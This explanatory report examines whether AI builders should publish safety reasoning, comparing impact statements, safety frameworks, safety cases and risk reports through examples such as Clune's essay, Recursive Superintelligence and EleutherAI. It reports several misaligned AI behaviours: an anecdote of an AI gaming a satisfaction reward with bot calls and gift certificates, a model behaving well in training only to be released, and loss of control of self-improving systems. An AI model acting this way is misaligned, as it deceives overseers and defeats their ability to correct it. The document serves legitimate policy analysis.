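# Should AI developers publish their safety reasoning alongside dangerous projects?

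## What a published safety statement is

In a published safety statement, the people building an AI project explain its dangers, why they are going ahead and what they are doing about the risk. A statement can range from a few sentences at the end of a research paper to a report of nearly two hundred pages. AI researchers and companies have published many since 2020, and people who worry about AI disagree over how much good the statements do.

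This report covers projects whose dangers the builders can foresee. Many are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its code or help a criminal break into it, and a model that designs biological sequences could contribute to a vaccine or to a weapon. Some projects aim for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. This could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them, even if no one misuses the systems.

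Anyone who announces a project like this can either explain how they weighed the dangers or leave them out. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, explains his reasoning. He expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases, to outweigh the risks. He thinks humanity will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so he would rather help make it safe. He also believes that self-improving methods can find and patch dangerous behaviour in other models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of releasing models without a loss-of-control assessment that it had committed to publish.

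### Thinking, writing and publishing

People who call for safety statements usually demand that builders think about the dangers, write down their thinking, and publish it. A builder can meet one of these demands without meeting the others.

A challenge from 2022 shows them side by side. Rob Bensinger wrote it on behalf of two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. It concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He urged two AI companies, Anthropic and DeepMind, to come up with an alignment plan, write it up in some form, and then announce it in public with the sensitive parts blurred. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan at all. Soares guessed instead that various people inside each company had plans, or pieces of plans, and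 that the organisation had never agreed on one. If Soares was right, plenty of thinking had happened and nobody had settled it on paper. (Bensinger had not shown the companies a draft, and he allowed that all of this might be mistaken.)

Bensinger's reasons for writing a plan differ from his reasons for announcing it. A project that writes its plan down has to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where its staff can notice that two of them conflict or that new evidence has undermined one. This helps even if nobody outside the project reads the plan. Announcing the plan lets the rest of the field debate it and makes organisations compete to have the most sensible one. But a detailed public plan might also reveal how to build more capable systems, a risk that private writing mostly avoids. Bensinger accepted some blurring partly for that reason.

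Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how much a published document can differ from the one originally written. Under the policy, Anthropic writes periodic reports on the risks of its models and shares the complete text with at least 200 employees. Its other regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. The public gets another version, from which Anthropic may cut material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons. Only the public version is a safety statement, though someone who wants to know whether Anthropic has thought hard about a danger might learn more from the complete internal text.

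A published statement also doesn't prove that the thinking came before the decision. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, about the statements that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, asked authors to attach to their papers. Researchers have finished the project by the time they submit a paper, whereas university ethics boards and funding bodies ask their questions much earlier, when the answers can still change the work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) similarly advises researchers to weigh the impacts before starting a project and use what they learn to guide it. The institute proposed that researchers publish the results they expect, including the social effects, before they begin, much as many psychologists already publish their hypotheses and methods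 before an experiment. Researchers who have had to consider the harms of one project in a late statement may still choose the next one differently, which is among the benefits Prunkl and colleagues hope the requirement will have.

### The forms a statement can take

There are seven main forms, and the order below runs roughly from the shortest and least formal to the longest and most formal.

An impact statement is a short section of a research paper that discusses the work's possible effects on society, often because a conference asks for it. In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS told authors to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes". A personal or company essay has no set contents. Clune's essay is well under a thousand words, and he chose which questions to answer.

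An organisational plan is more specific because it sets out how a company intends to make its future systems safe. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the plan that prompted Bensinger's challenge, proposed training AI systems with human feedback, then training systems to help people judge other systems' work, and eventually handing much of the alignment research to AI. It also listed limitations, including that a model capable of helping with the research might already be too dangerous to use.

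A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023 and compares existing frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In a typical clause, the company promises that if its tests find that a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, it will add safeguards before releasing the model and protect it more tightly against theft. For an individual model, the company publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place.

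A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Engineers could in principle hold it to a very high standard. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* describes a version in which a company might have to show that it has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime.

A risk report periodically gathers the evidence for and against danger at a company, but it does not have to conclude that the company's systems are safe. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, describes the idea most fully in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. Its ideal report would cover past incidents, whether the company kept its own commitments, and interviews with employees about the risks they see, but would not have to make any specific claim about the level of risk.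 Anthropic, by contrast, requires its own reports to give an overall assessment and explain whether the company believes that the benefits justify the risks. Its August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

| Form | Who writes it | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | The authors of a research paper | On submitting the finished paper | Reviewers, then the paper's readers |
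| Essay | A founder, researcher or company | Whenever they choose | The general public |
| Organisational plan | A company's research leads | Before the systems it concerns exist | Other developers and safety researchers |
| Safety framework | The company | Ideally before a model reaches the dangerous capabilities, with later revisions | Staff, the public and sometimes regulators |
| System card | The company | With a new model | Users and outside researchers |
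| Safety case | The developer | Before putting the system to a given use | Whoever decides whether to go ahead |
| Risk report | The company's own experts, or outsiders working inside it | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Staff, board and outside reviewers, with a redacted version for the public |

The distinctions between these forms are loose, especially between a safety case and a risk report. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) looks a lot like a safety case. It consists largely of eight numbered claims, mostly that some harm is unlikely or that safeguards would probably catch it, followed by a list of ways the argument could be wrong. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, titled a talk about an earlier document of this kind *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, but in the talk he called the document a risk report. The two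 forms differ most when evidence is missing. If a company cannot rule out a danger, its safety case has failed, but it can still write a good risk report that records the gap.

### From peer review to law

The modern demand for safety statements began with ordinary computing research. In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) set out a proposal they had first made in 2018 as members of an academy run by the ACM, the main professional society for computing. They complained that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their work and rarely mentioned the harms, as if doctors wrote about what a treatment cures but not its side effects. They wanted peer reviewers, the researchers who judge whether a paper deserves publication, to insist that every paper and grant proposal consider its likely negative effects as well as its positive ones, and support both with citations.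 As a first test, they suggested that authors should have to address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage.

They wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals that seemed likely to do more harm than good, since taxpayers have no reason to fund research that will hurt them. They thought finished papers of the same kind should still be published, but that the field should judge researchers on their choice of projects. Someone who kept choosing harmful projects should find it harder to get a job or a promotion, much as a plagiarist does.

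Peer review has little influence over companies that release products without submitting papers. Hecht and colleagues suggested that journalists could ask these companies to list the downsides of their technology, and call other researchers if a company offered only upsides. They also predicted that some authors would paste the same boilerplate into paper after paper, but thought even boilerplate would be better than silence. That claim is more debatable than they made it sound, because a reader might take a stock paragraph as a sign that somebody had checked.

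NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist a year later (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021, *AI Ethics Statements*). OpenAI published its alignment plan in August 2022. Anthropic released the first safety framework in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. From January 2026, a California law, SB 53, required large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and comply with a framework. Anthropic added risk reports to its policy the following month. In eight years, the request had moved from academic researchers to some of the largest AI companies, and it had become a legal duty for part of the industry.

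### Where people disagree

People take four main positions on whether builders should publish such statements. Some hold that anyone who builds something dangerous owes the public an explanation. Others, including Redwood Research, want companies to focus on publishing evidence of risk, and worry that staff who set out to argue for safety will stop looking for danger. Sceptics think safety statements mainly make companies look responsible, and that a careless company can produce one about as easily as a careful one. A fourth group objects that publishing can do harm, such as by spreading dangerous knowledge, or that the demand falls on the wrong people.

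Much of this disagreement depends on two factual questions: whether writing a statement changes what the builders do, and whether publishing it lets outsiders hold them to it. If writing changes decisions but outsiders can do nothing with the published text, a candid internal document would deliver most of the benefit, and the case for publication would have to rest on something else, such as what builders owe the people they put at risk. If writing changes nothing by itself but outsiders can enforce what they read, a private document is nearly worthless, and what a company cuts before publishing matters a great deal.

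## What the statements contain

A safety statement can change a builder's decision, or help outsiders enforce one, only if it contains something specific enough to act on. Suppose that a company is about to release a model that finds flaws in software. Its statement could have eight parts:

- The dangers. A criminal gang might use the model to find a way into a hospital's computers.
- The expected benefits. Software makers could repair flaws before anyone exploits them.
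- The reason for going ahead. Benefits alone don't settle this, because the same benefits might arrive more safely a year later, or from someone else. The company might argue that a rival will release a similar model within months and that defenders need a head start.
- The safeguards. For the first few months, the company might give the model only to security teams that it has vetted.
- What the company is withholding. It might keep back the details of flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and tell readers that it has done so.
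- The evidence. This could include tests of how often the model breaks into practice systems and how often the safeguards stop it.
- The risk that remains. Someone could still steal a vetted team's password.
- Stopping conditions, which are stated observations that would lead the builders to halt or change the project. The company might promise to withdraw the model if investigators trace a real attack to it.

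Outsiders can check some parts of a statement more easily than others. They can only argue about the benefits a company claims, but if the company promises to withdraw the model after an attack and then leaves it online, anyone can see that it broke its promise. Careful developers therefore have a reason to include stopping conditions like this one, while others have a reason to omit them.

### Clune's essay

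Jeff Clune's essay on self-improving AI is worth comparing with this list because he clearly cares about the danger. He has co-written a paper in *Science* about managing extreme AI risks and has advised American, European and Canadian officials. For over a decade he has thought about whether to do this work, and he has lost sleep over it. He published the essay in May 2026, when his company, Recursive Superintelligence, announced that it had raised $650 million.

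Clune gives the most detail about the benefits. He writes about children dying of leukemia, parents with Alzheimer's, dirty water and mass extinction, and he thinks artificial superintelligence could relieve or end all of them. He is much vaguer about the dangers. He calls the risks "tremendous", expects "massive disruption" along the way, and warns that open-ended algorithms, which keep generating new problems to solve instead of working on a fixed one, can surprise the people who run them. But he never describes how a self-improving system could go wrong. Readers would have to look for that in the older papers he cites, one of which is about the tension between control and creativity in open-ended AI.

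This makes it hard to assess his judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks. He compares a list of diseases with risks he hasn't described, and he doesn't say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. Two people could agree with everything he writes about leukemia and still disagree about whether to build the technology, if one puts the chance of losing control at one in a thousand and the other at one in five.

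Clune's reason for going ahead, that humanity will build self-improving AI anyway, isn't enough to justify starting a company. The company also has to make the technology safer than it would otherwise be, without bringing it much closer before people know how to control it. Clune promises to work hard on safety, but he doesn't discuss whether Recursive will speed up the technology's development.

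In July he told *Der Spiegel* that there was about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five, according to Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026). By that forecast, there is an even chance it will take longer than five years. Even if it is certain to arrive eventually, a few extra years could make a big difference to the people trying to make it safe. Recursive, meanwhile, calls its approach the "fastest path to superintelligence" in its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*.

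Inevitability can also depend on what everyone believes. If two companies each start because they expect the other to, both will be right, even if neither would have started alone. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, to analyse whether to start when another party faces the same choice. Conitzer also argues that nobody yet has clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If he is right, Clune's confidence that things will probably go well needs more support than a short essay can give.

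Clune's argument about safety methods is more concrete. He and his colleagues have developed several tools for finding weaknesses in AI models. One, Rainbow Teaming, automatically generates a wide range of prompts meant to make a language model misbehave, so that developers can fix what goes wrong. Clune says Recursive will keep developing such tools. But finding failures in a finished model is different from controlling a system that keeps rewriting itself, and he doesn't explain what the company would do if a tool found a failure that nobody could fix.

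Clune ends by promising that Recursive will "prioritize safety and alignment" and scale up those efforts "as needed". It would be very hard to show that the company had broken either promise, because he doesn't say how much effort safety will get or who decides what is needed. He could have promised, for example, to spend a fifth of the company's computing power on safety, or to let an outside group test each new system before it runs unsupervised. He also doesn't say what would make him stop. Given how seriously he takes the risks, he has presumably thought about this, and his answer would be one of the most informative things he could publish.

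### What Recursive has published since

A personal essay doesn't also have to serve as company policy, so these gaps would matter less if Recursive had filled them elsewhere. But the company's announcements have been much more specific about speed than about safety.

At its launch, Recursive Superintelligence wrote that the benefits of "safely creating such an advance" were hard to overstate, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reported that the company planned to launch a "Level 1" autonomous training system in the middle of the year, and mentioned no accompanying safety milestone. In July, Recursive agreed to a $410 million deal for Amazon's computing services. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale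 self-improving AI* describes Recursive's AI as running experiments on how to "safely improve itself", and quotes a prediction that the company's advantage will compound as its research loops "run autonomously".

In October, Recursive released its first model, Flint, which writes code and is small enough to run on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, an automated research system called the Eureka Machine helped to develop nearly every part of the model, and a small team finished the work in under four months. The company explains there in some detail how the system searched for a good architecture, compressed the model and made it run faster, but not what the system could change without approval or when a person checked its work. A small coding model probably doesn't need a long safety statement. There is more reason to publish one for the Eureka Machine, since Recursive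 hopes to use automated AI research to reach the self-improving AI that worried Clune.

Recursive also let anyone download Flint's 40 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It can't take them back, so a stopping condition that would withdraw the model can no longer work.

At a conference in December, the company's chief executive, Richard Socher, gave the fullest account of its thinking since the essay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*, reports three reasons he gave for thinking the fear is overblown. Self-improving AI would still need computing power, just as robots that build robots would still need supplies. Companies would turn off a badly misaligned AI because they couldn't profit from it. A pause would only help whoever is already ahead.

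Socher did name a safeguard. Recursive's staff define the rewards and the environments in which the AI improves itself, and he believes this gives them enough control. But he also told a story that suggests an AI can earn a reward people have defined in ways nobody wanted. If someone tells an AI to raise a customer satisfaction score, he said, the quickest way is to build a million bots that call the hotline and leave top ratings. When the ratings had to come from real customers, the AI gave out a $1,000 gift certificate for every call.

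His point about turning off a misaligned AI is the closest anyone at Recursive comes to a stopping condition in these statements. But he didn't say what the company would have to observe before turning it off, and as Lichtenberg notes, he assumes that people would still be able to. Socher also criticised other labs for letting groups of agents (AI systems that act on their own) run without careful monitoring. Recursive could support this criticism by publishing how it monitors its own agents.

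The two founders differ on the risks of AI. Clune writes that he has deep empathy for people who worry about self-improving AI and counts himself as one of them. Socher dismissed doomsday stories as "sci-fi scenarios that are sometimes now disguised as research". A reader can't tell which of them speaks for Recursive on loss of control.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune helped to write a more useful statement a year earlier, as one of the paper's two senior authors, in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a system that rewrites its own code. The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive and has that agent study its own test results, propose an improvement and edit its own code. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive. After 80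 rounds, the best agent scored 50% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent.

The paper covers several items on the list that Clune's essay leaves out. The team ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the damage a program can do. People oversaw the experiments, and the team could trace each change the system made to itself. In an appendix, the team states that the work was never unsafe but that scaled-up versions could be. The team published its code, so a sceptical reader can examine much of this directly.

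Two other limits made the system easier to control. The language model inside each agent stayed fixed, and the system couldn't modify the process that chose which agents to develop further. The team left out retraining the language model because it would have been expensive and complicated, and they list letting the system modify its own selection process as future work, so they didn't present either limit as a permanent safety rule. If builders intend to remove a safeguard, readers need to know what evidence the builders will want first. By October 2026, Recursive's Eureka Machine was helping design the training of a whole new model, which is close to the step Zhang and colleagues had put off.

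### EleutherAI's essay

EleutherAI made a stronger version of the inevitability argument in 2021. The group had formed on a chat server the year before to replicate GPT-3, a large language model whose parameters OpenAI had kept private. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* argues that safety researchers without much money needed a large model to study. It also claims that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release came when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It adds that withholding language models would do little against disinformation, since troll farms were already cheap and recommendation algorithms already boosted falsehoods.

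Like Clune, EleutherAI argued that others would build the technology anyway, but it supported this by naming six comparable models from other organisations and citing OpenAI's estimate that it was at best about six months ahead of anyone replicating its work. Clune offers no such list, and could hardly do so, because he wants to build something that doesn't exist yet. EleutherAI's reasoning makes his position look worse, because if most of the damage comes from the first public proof that a technology works, the first company to build a self-improving AI does far more harm than those that copy it.

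The 99% figure is much weaker, because EleutherAI doesn't say where it came from. It is probably best read as "nearly all". The group also argued that models of this size couldn't be world-endingly dangerous, because GPT-3 already existed and nothing terrible had happened. That argument was reasonable for a copy of an existing model, but it wouldn't help anyone judge a new one.

EleutherAI released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the world's largest open-source language model, with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of GPT-3. As the group had predicted, none of these models caused a catastrophe.

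EleutherAI's essay also has something close to a stopping condition. The group wrote that it would not release a model with one quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. This is a specific number, so anyone can check whether EleutherAI has crossed it. But the limit was 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so it didn't constrain anything the group was likely to do. It also applied only to releasing such a model, not to building one. Size has also turned out to be a poor guide to ability. Flint has less than a quarter of GPT-3's parameters and can do programming work that was far beyond GPT-3. A limit based on what a model can do would have stayed useful for longer.

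| Part | Clune on self-improving AI, 2026 | EleutherAI on releasing a language model, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | "Tremendous" risks, with no scenario | Disinformation, and unknown dangers from much larger models |
| Benefits | Curing diseases, abundance, education | Safety research by people without much money |
| Reason for going ahead | Someone will build it anyway | Others are already building it |
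| Safeguards | Tools for finding and fixing failures | None for the model itself |
| What is withheld | Not discussed | Nothing at this size |
| Evidence | Papers by Clune and his colleagues on risks and safety tools | Six comparable models and an estimate of OpenAI's lead |
| Remaining risk | Acknowledged, with no estimate | Very unclear when larger models will become dangerous |
| Stopping condition | None | No release at one quadrillion parameters |

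### Evo 2 and other biological models

Evo 2 is a 40-billion-parameter model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Its developers left certain viral sequences out of the training data to make the model less useful to someone trying to design a dangerous virus. According to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the AI research group Epoch AI, they are also among the few developers of specialised biology models to report checking for risks before release.

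The developers describe this safeguard precisely enough for readers to work out how it might fail. Anyone can download Evo 2's parameters, so someone who has the missing sequences could train the model on them and recover some of the missing ability. Epoch AI makes this point about open models in general, and it doesn't count a safeguard as evidence that a model is safe. It also keeps the details of safeguards out of its public database and shares them only with people with a legitimate reason to ask.

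Most developers of biological models report no safeguards. Epoch AI looked at 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2% and risk assessments for 2.5%. An earlier count, in Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found safeguards for fewer than 3%.

The average combines two groups with very different rates. Of the most advanced general-purpose language models, which also contain a lot of biological knowledge, 95% had documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other biological models. Companies with safety teams make most of the language models, whereas universities make the great majority of the publicly documented biology models.

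Many of the models behind these figures predict the properties of harmless molecules or help to design ordinary drugs, so their developers may have had little to assess. Some developers may also have considered misuse without writing about it. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information from papers, then checked by hand every model that seemed to have a safeguard. That would catch safeguards the software had wrongly identified, but not ones it had missed, so the true figure could be somewhat higher, though it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

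### What happens when a conference asks

Music research is much less dangerous than virology, but it offers a useful comparison because some of its conferences have invited authors to write about harms and others have required it. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) studied ISMIR, a music research conference that in 2024 offered authors an optional extra page for ethics, so a statement took no space from the paper itself. Only 37 of 133 papers included one, with a median length of 148 words. Six of the 37 statements reported only that an ethics board had approved the project, and two more didn't discuss any harm. The other 29, from 22% of all the papers, described ways the work might hurt someone.

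The same team looked at 25 prominent papers on AI music generation, most of them written largely by people in industry. Twelve had no ethics statement. Only two of the other 13 raised possible copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 useful statements at the conference. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of even acknowledging the problem. One team had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify and used its statement to defend this as legal. The samples are small and the papers differ in other ways, but the pattern is worrying because a company that fears a lawsuit may leave out the danger it knows most about.

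Requiring a statement gets many more people to write one. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites figures from the NeurIPS organisers showing that only about 9% of submissions lacked a statement when the conference required one in 2020. Most statements were about 100 words long. NeurIPS also told researchers submitting theoretical papers that they could simply write that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society.

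Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 of the published statements and sorted their themes. Authors mainly described the possible effects of their work, and sometimes suggested how to reduce harm in future. Some worked through a specific case, such as the use of their method in parole decisions, while others only named a field where people might apply the work. Some listed only benefits. Others attributed the danger to someone else's later mistake, such as a worker entering the wrong data or a designer giving the system the wrong target. These risks can be real, but they are also the easiest for an author to admit, because they don't call the project itself into question.

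The wording of the request seems to affect what authors write about. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement and asks for information about funding, conflicts of interest, participant consent and animal welfare. Authors can also add other ethical context. Barnett and colleagues found this statement in 49 of 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025. Many were a single paragraph that followed the guidelines closely, and few covered much beyond funding and participant recruitment. NeurIPS asked for good and bad outcomes, and most authors described both or only the good ones. Neither conference asked authors why they had gone ahead with the research or what would have made them stop.

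## The view that builders of dangerous projects owe the public an explanation

There are five main arguments for this view. Writing a plan down exposes its assumptions, and publishing it lets outsiders find errors. Companies that publish their plans can compete to have the soundest one. Builders owe an explanation to the people they put at risk. And if builders keep quiet, people may reasonably assume the builders are reckless. These arguments have different premises, so someone who doubts that outsiders ever find errors worth fixing could still think builders owe people an explanation.

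### Writing down a plan

In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022), Rob Bensinger challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to follow OpenAI's example and publish alignment plans. He reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which he summarized as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but strongly supported its decision to have a plan and tell people what it was.

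The argument for writing a plan assumes that a large project depends on unstated beliefs, some of which are wrong or conflict with each other. OpenAI warned that its own plan depends on a model being able to help with alignment research before it is too dangerous to use. The company also admitted that it was underinvesting in two important fields, robustness (making AI behave well in unfamiliar situations) and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), and invited people who worked on them to apply for a job.

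Bensinger didn't expect any plan to survive unchanged, and he was happy for a company's plan to branch on questions it hoped to answer later. But he wanted more than a promise to work out how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and then be very conscientious with it.

One reader asked about the plan of Bensinger's own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A staff member replied that MIRI didn't currently have an organisational plan for solving alignment, and was funding any idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope". The staff member added that a plan is crucial for organisations trying to build AGI, and that MIRI wasn't one of them. That is a good answer if the duty to publish a plan comes from building something dangerous, but less good if the point is to give the field more plans to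 debate, because people could learn from MIRI's plan too.

### Finding errors

The case for publishing a plan, as well as writing it, starts from the premise that outsiders can see mistakes the builders have missed. Yudkowsky tested this in a loose way by challenging readers to write their own critiques of OpenAI's plan before he and Soares published theirs. He hoped to find that the field no longer needed the two of them to point out its errors.

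Several people tried to evaluate OpenAI's alignment plan. One spent about two hours on it and noticed a timing problem. Alignment researchers would use each new model to help make the next one safe, but other staff would presumably be building the next one in the meantime. So OpenAI needed either a way to hold back the next model until the alignment work was ready, or a good reason to think the current one couldn't cause a catastrophe before then. The reader saw no evidence that OpenAI could hold anything back, and suggested that it publish predictions that would test its assumptions and set up a process for changing course if they failed.

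Another reader objected that good behaviour in training is poor evidence of good goals, because a model that knows people will release it only if it behaves well has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raised the worry that AI assistants good enough to speed up alignment research might also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

These are serious objections, but it is hard to know how many were new to OpenAI. Jan Leike, who wrote the plan with two others, had written about the last of them in March 2022, five months before the plan came out. The reader who spotted the timing problem made about a dozen points but claimed only three as original. Three others came more or less directly from MIRI, and the reader thought the rest were probably inspired by something they had read. Still, OpenAI welcomed the criticism. Leike thanked the critics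 and answered common objections in *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, which he hoped would also give them more to criticise. In the comments on *OpenAI's alignment plans*, an OpenAI employee admitted they were unsure the approach would work in the worst case.

Builders also have to act on the errors that outsiders find. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent Soares a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company's account of why and how it was building AGI. Soares later published his comments next to the final text, so readers can see what changed. Altman had written that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the dangers of releasing its models came to outweigh the benefits. Soares replied that this was too vague to understand. In the published version, OpenAI would change its plans "around continuous deployment", its practice of releasing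 a series of increasingly powerful models. This is clearer but narrower, because it no longer seems to cover plans to build the models.

Soares had also complained that work on making AI more capable was running far ahead of alignment, and Altman added a sentence on the importance of increasing the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Soares thought that Altman had reworded the text to allow for more views, including some of Soares's, but had not changed his position on their main disagreements. He was glad that OpenAI had stated its concerns in public, but wrote that "the actions are what ultimately matter, not the words". This was one draft and one critic, but it suggests that it is easier to get a company to change its wording than its views.

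### Competing to have the soundest plan

By the following spring, all three companies had published something. One reader's list dates DeepMind's statement to 7 March 2023, and Anthropic released *Core views on AI safety* (2023) the next day. Anthropic wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade, and that it wasn't confident this would go well. It said its motto had been "show, don't tell". The challenge may have helped prompt Anthropic to explain its strategy, but the reason it gave was that more people had become aware of AI progress.

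Competition can improve these plans only if readers can tell which ones are better and companies care what those readers think. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who publishes his working notes online, found Anthropic's essay "awfully unpersuasive". He could find no discussion of the incentives that would push its founders, funders and employees to go faster, or of why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. A rival could use his notes to write a better essay, but it is harder to know whether the rival's plan would also improve.

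Publishing also makes it easier to see when a company changes its mind. In a later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series. The change matters a lot for safety because a company that expects gradual progress can hope to learn from its mistakes along the way. Readers of the statement can ask what persuaded OpenAI to change its view.

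### What builders owe the people they put at risk

The argument from consent is that the project could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, and that anyone who exposes others to such a risk owes them an explanation. The argument doesn't depend on anyone finding an error. One reader of Bensinger's challenge described the obligation as a duty of care, writing that if a small group is doing something with even a small chance of ending humanity, everyone else should be able to expect that group to educate and engage them before it reaches a point of no return.

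The duty to explain is stronger when the harm would be enormous and nobody can avoid it. A critic might object that people impose risks on each other all the time without publishing their reasons, as drivers do. Driving is different because most people accept its risks in return for being able to travel, the law limits how others drive, and a single driver can kill only so many people.

Explaining a risk to people is different from getting their consent. A surgeon has to stop if the patient hears the explanation and refuses the operation, but a company can carry on if someone reads its safety statement and objects. Anyone who takes this argument seriously should therefore also want the people at risk, or a government acting for them, to have some power to refuse. A statement is a first step towards that, because people can't object to a risk they don't know about.

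This argument also calls for a different kind of document. A researcher looking for errors in OpenAI's plan needs technical detail. The reader who wrote about a duty of care pointed out that most of the public, including most elected officials, can't follow technical discussions. They would need a short, plain account of what could go wrong, how likely the builders think it is, and why they are building it anyway. A company would probably have to write two documents to satisfy both groups.

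### Silence, and Peter Barnett's model statement

To outsiders, a careful company that keeps its safety reasoning private can look the same as a company that has none. How much readers should infer from silence depends on how common it is among careful companies compared with careless ones. Suppose 80% of careful companies publish their reasoning and only 20% of careless ones do. A careless company is four times as likely to be silent as a careful one, so silence is a bad sign. But if only 10% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones publish, readers can infer almost nothing from silence.

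In 2022 it was still early to infer much from AI companies' silence about their plans. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, which some readers of Bensinger's post thought unfair. One reader would have been very surprised if either company had done very little strategic thinking, but less surprised if it had no agreed view or clear document. Others asked why Bensinger hadn't sent the companies a draft. He replied that he wanted more of these disagreements to happen in public, and that people should trust MIRI less if its guess was wrong.

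Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way for companies to avoid this kind of suspicion in *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (2023). He thought building AGI without knowing how to control it was a very bad idea, but accepted that some circumstances might make it more reasonable, such as a less careful company being about to build it first, or competition from China. He wanted companies to state which circumstances they were relying on, and drafted an example statement for them.

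In the model statement, the company admits that it is trying to build AGI and that this could cause human extinction. It says it wishes it didn't have to build AGI, but believes that going ahead makes extinction less likely in the present circumstances. It says it would stop in other circumstances. Barnett left a blank for the company to list "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make it strongly consider stopping. He wrote that companies without a statement like this shouldn't be surprised if people think they are being reckless.

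Such an explanation is demanding, because the reason for building AGI also determines when to stop. A company that is going ahead only because it expects a careless rival to win otherwise should be able to describe what would count as that rival dropping out. Jeff Clune's essay on self-improving AI gives a reason for building it, that somebody will do so anyway, but no condition for stopping.

One commenter made a smaller request, that each company publish a page on how dangerous it thinks powerful AI is and link to it whenever it uses words like "safety" and "catastrophe". Companies often use these words without explaining what they mean. The commenter would accept an optimistic page, because it would give critics a clear claim to disagree with. The commenter also suggested that companies publish at the same time, in case the first to be candid lost customers.

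Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already explained why the company was building AGI, though not what would make it stop. The commenter also doubted that companies wished they didn't have to build it. If they had no such wish, they couldn't honestly sign Barnett's statement, and an honest version would be more alarming because a change in circumstances might not make them stop.

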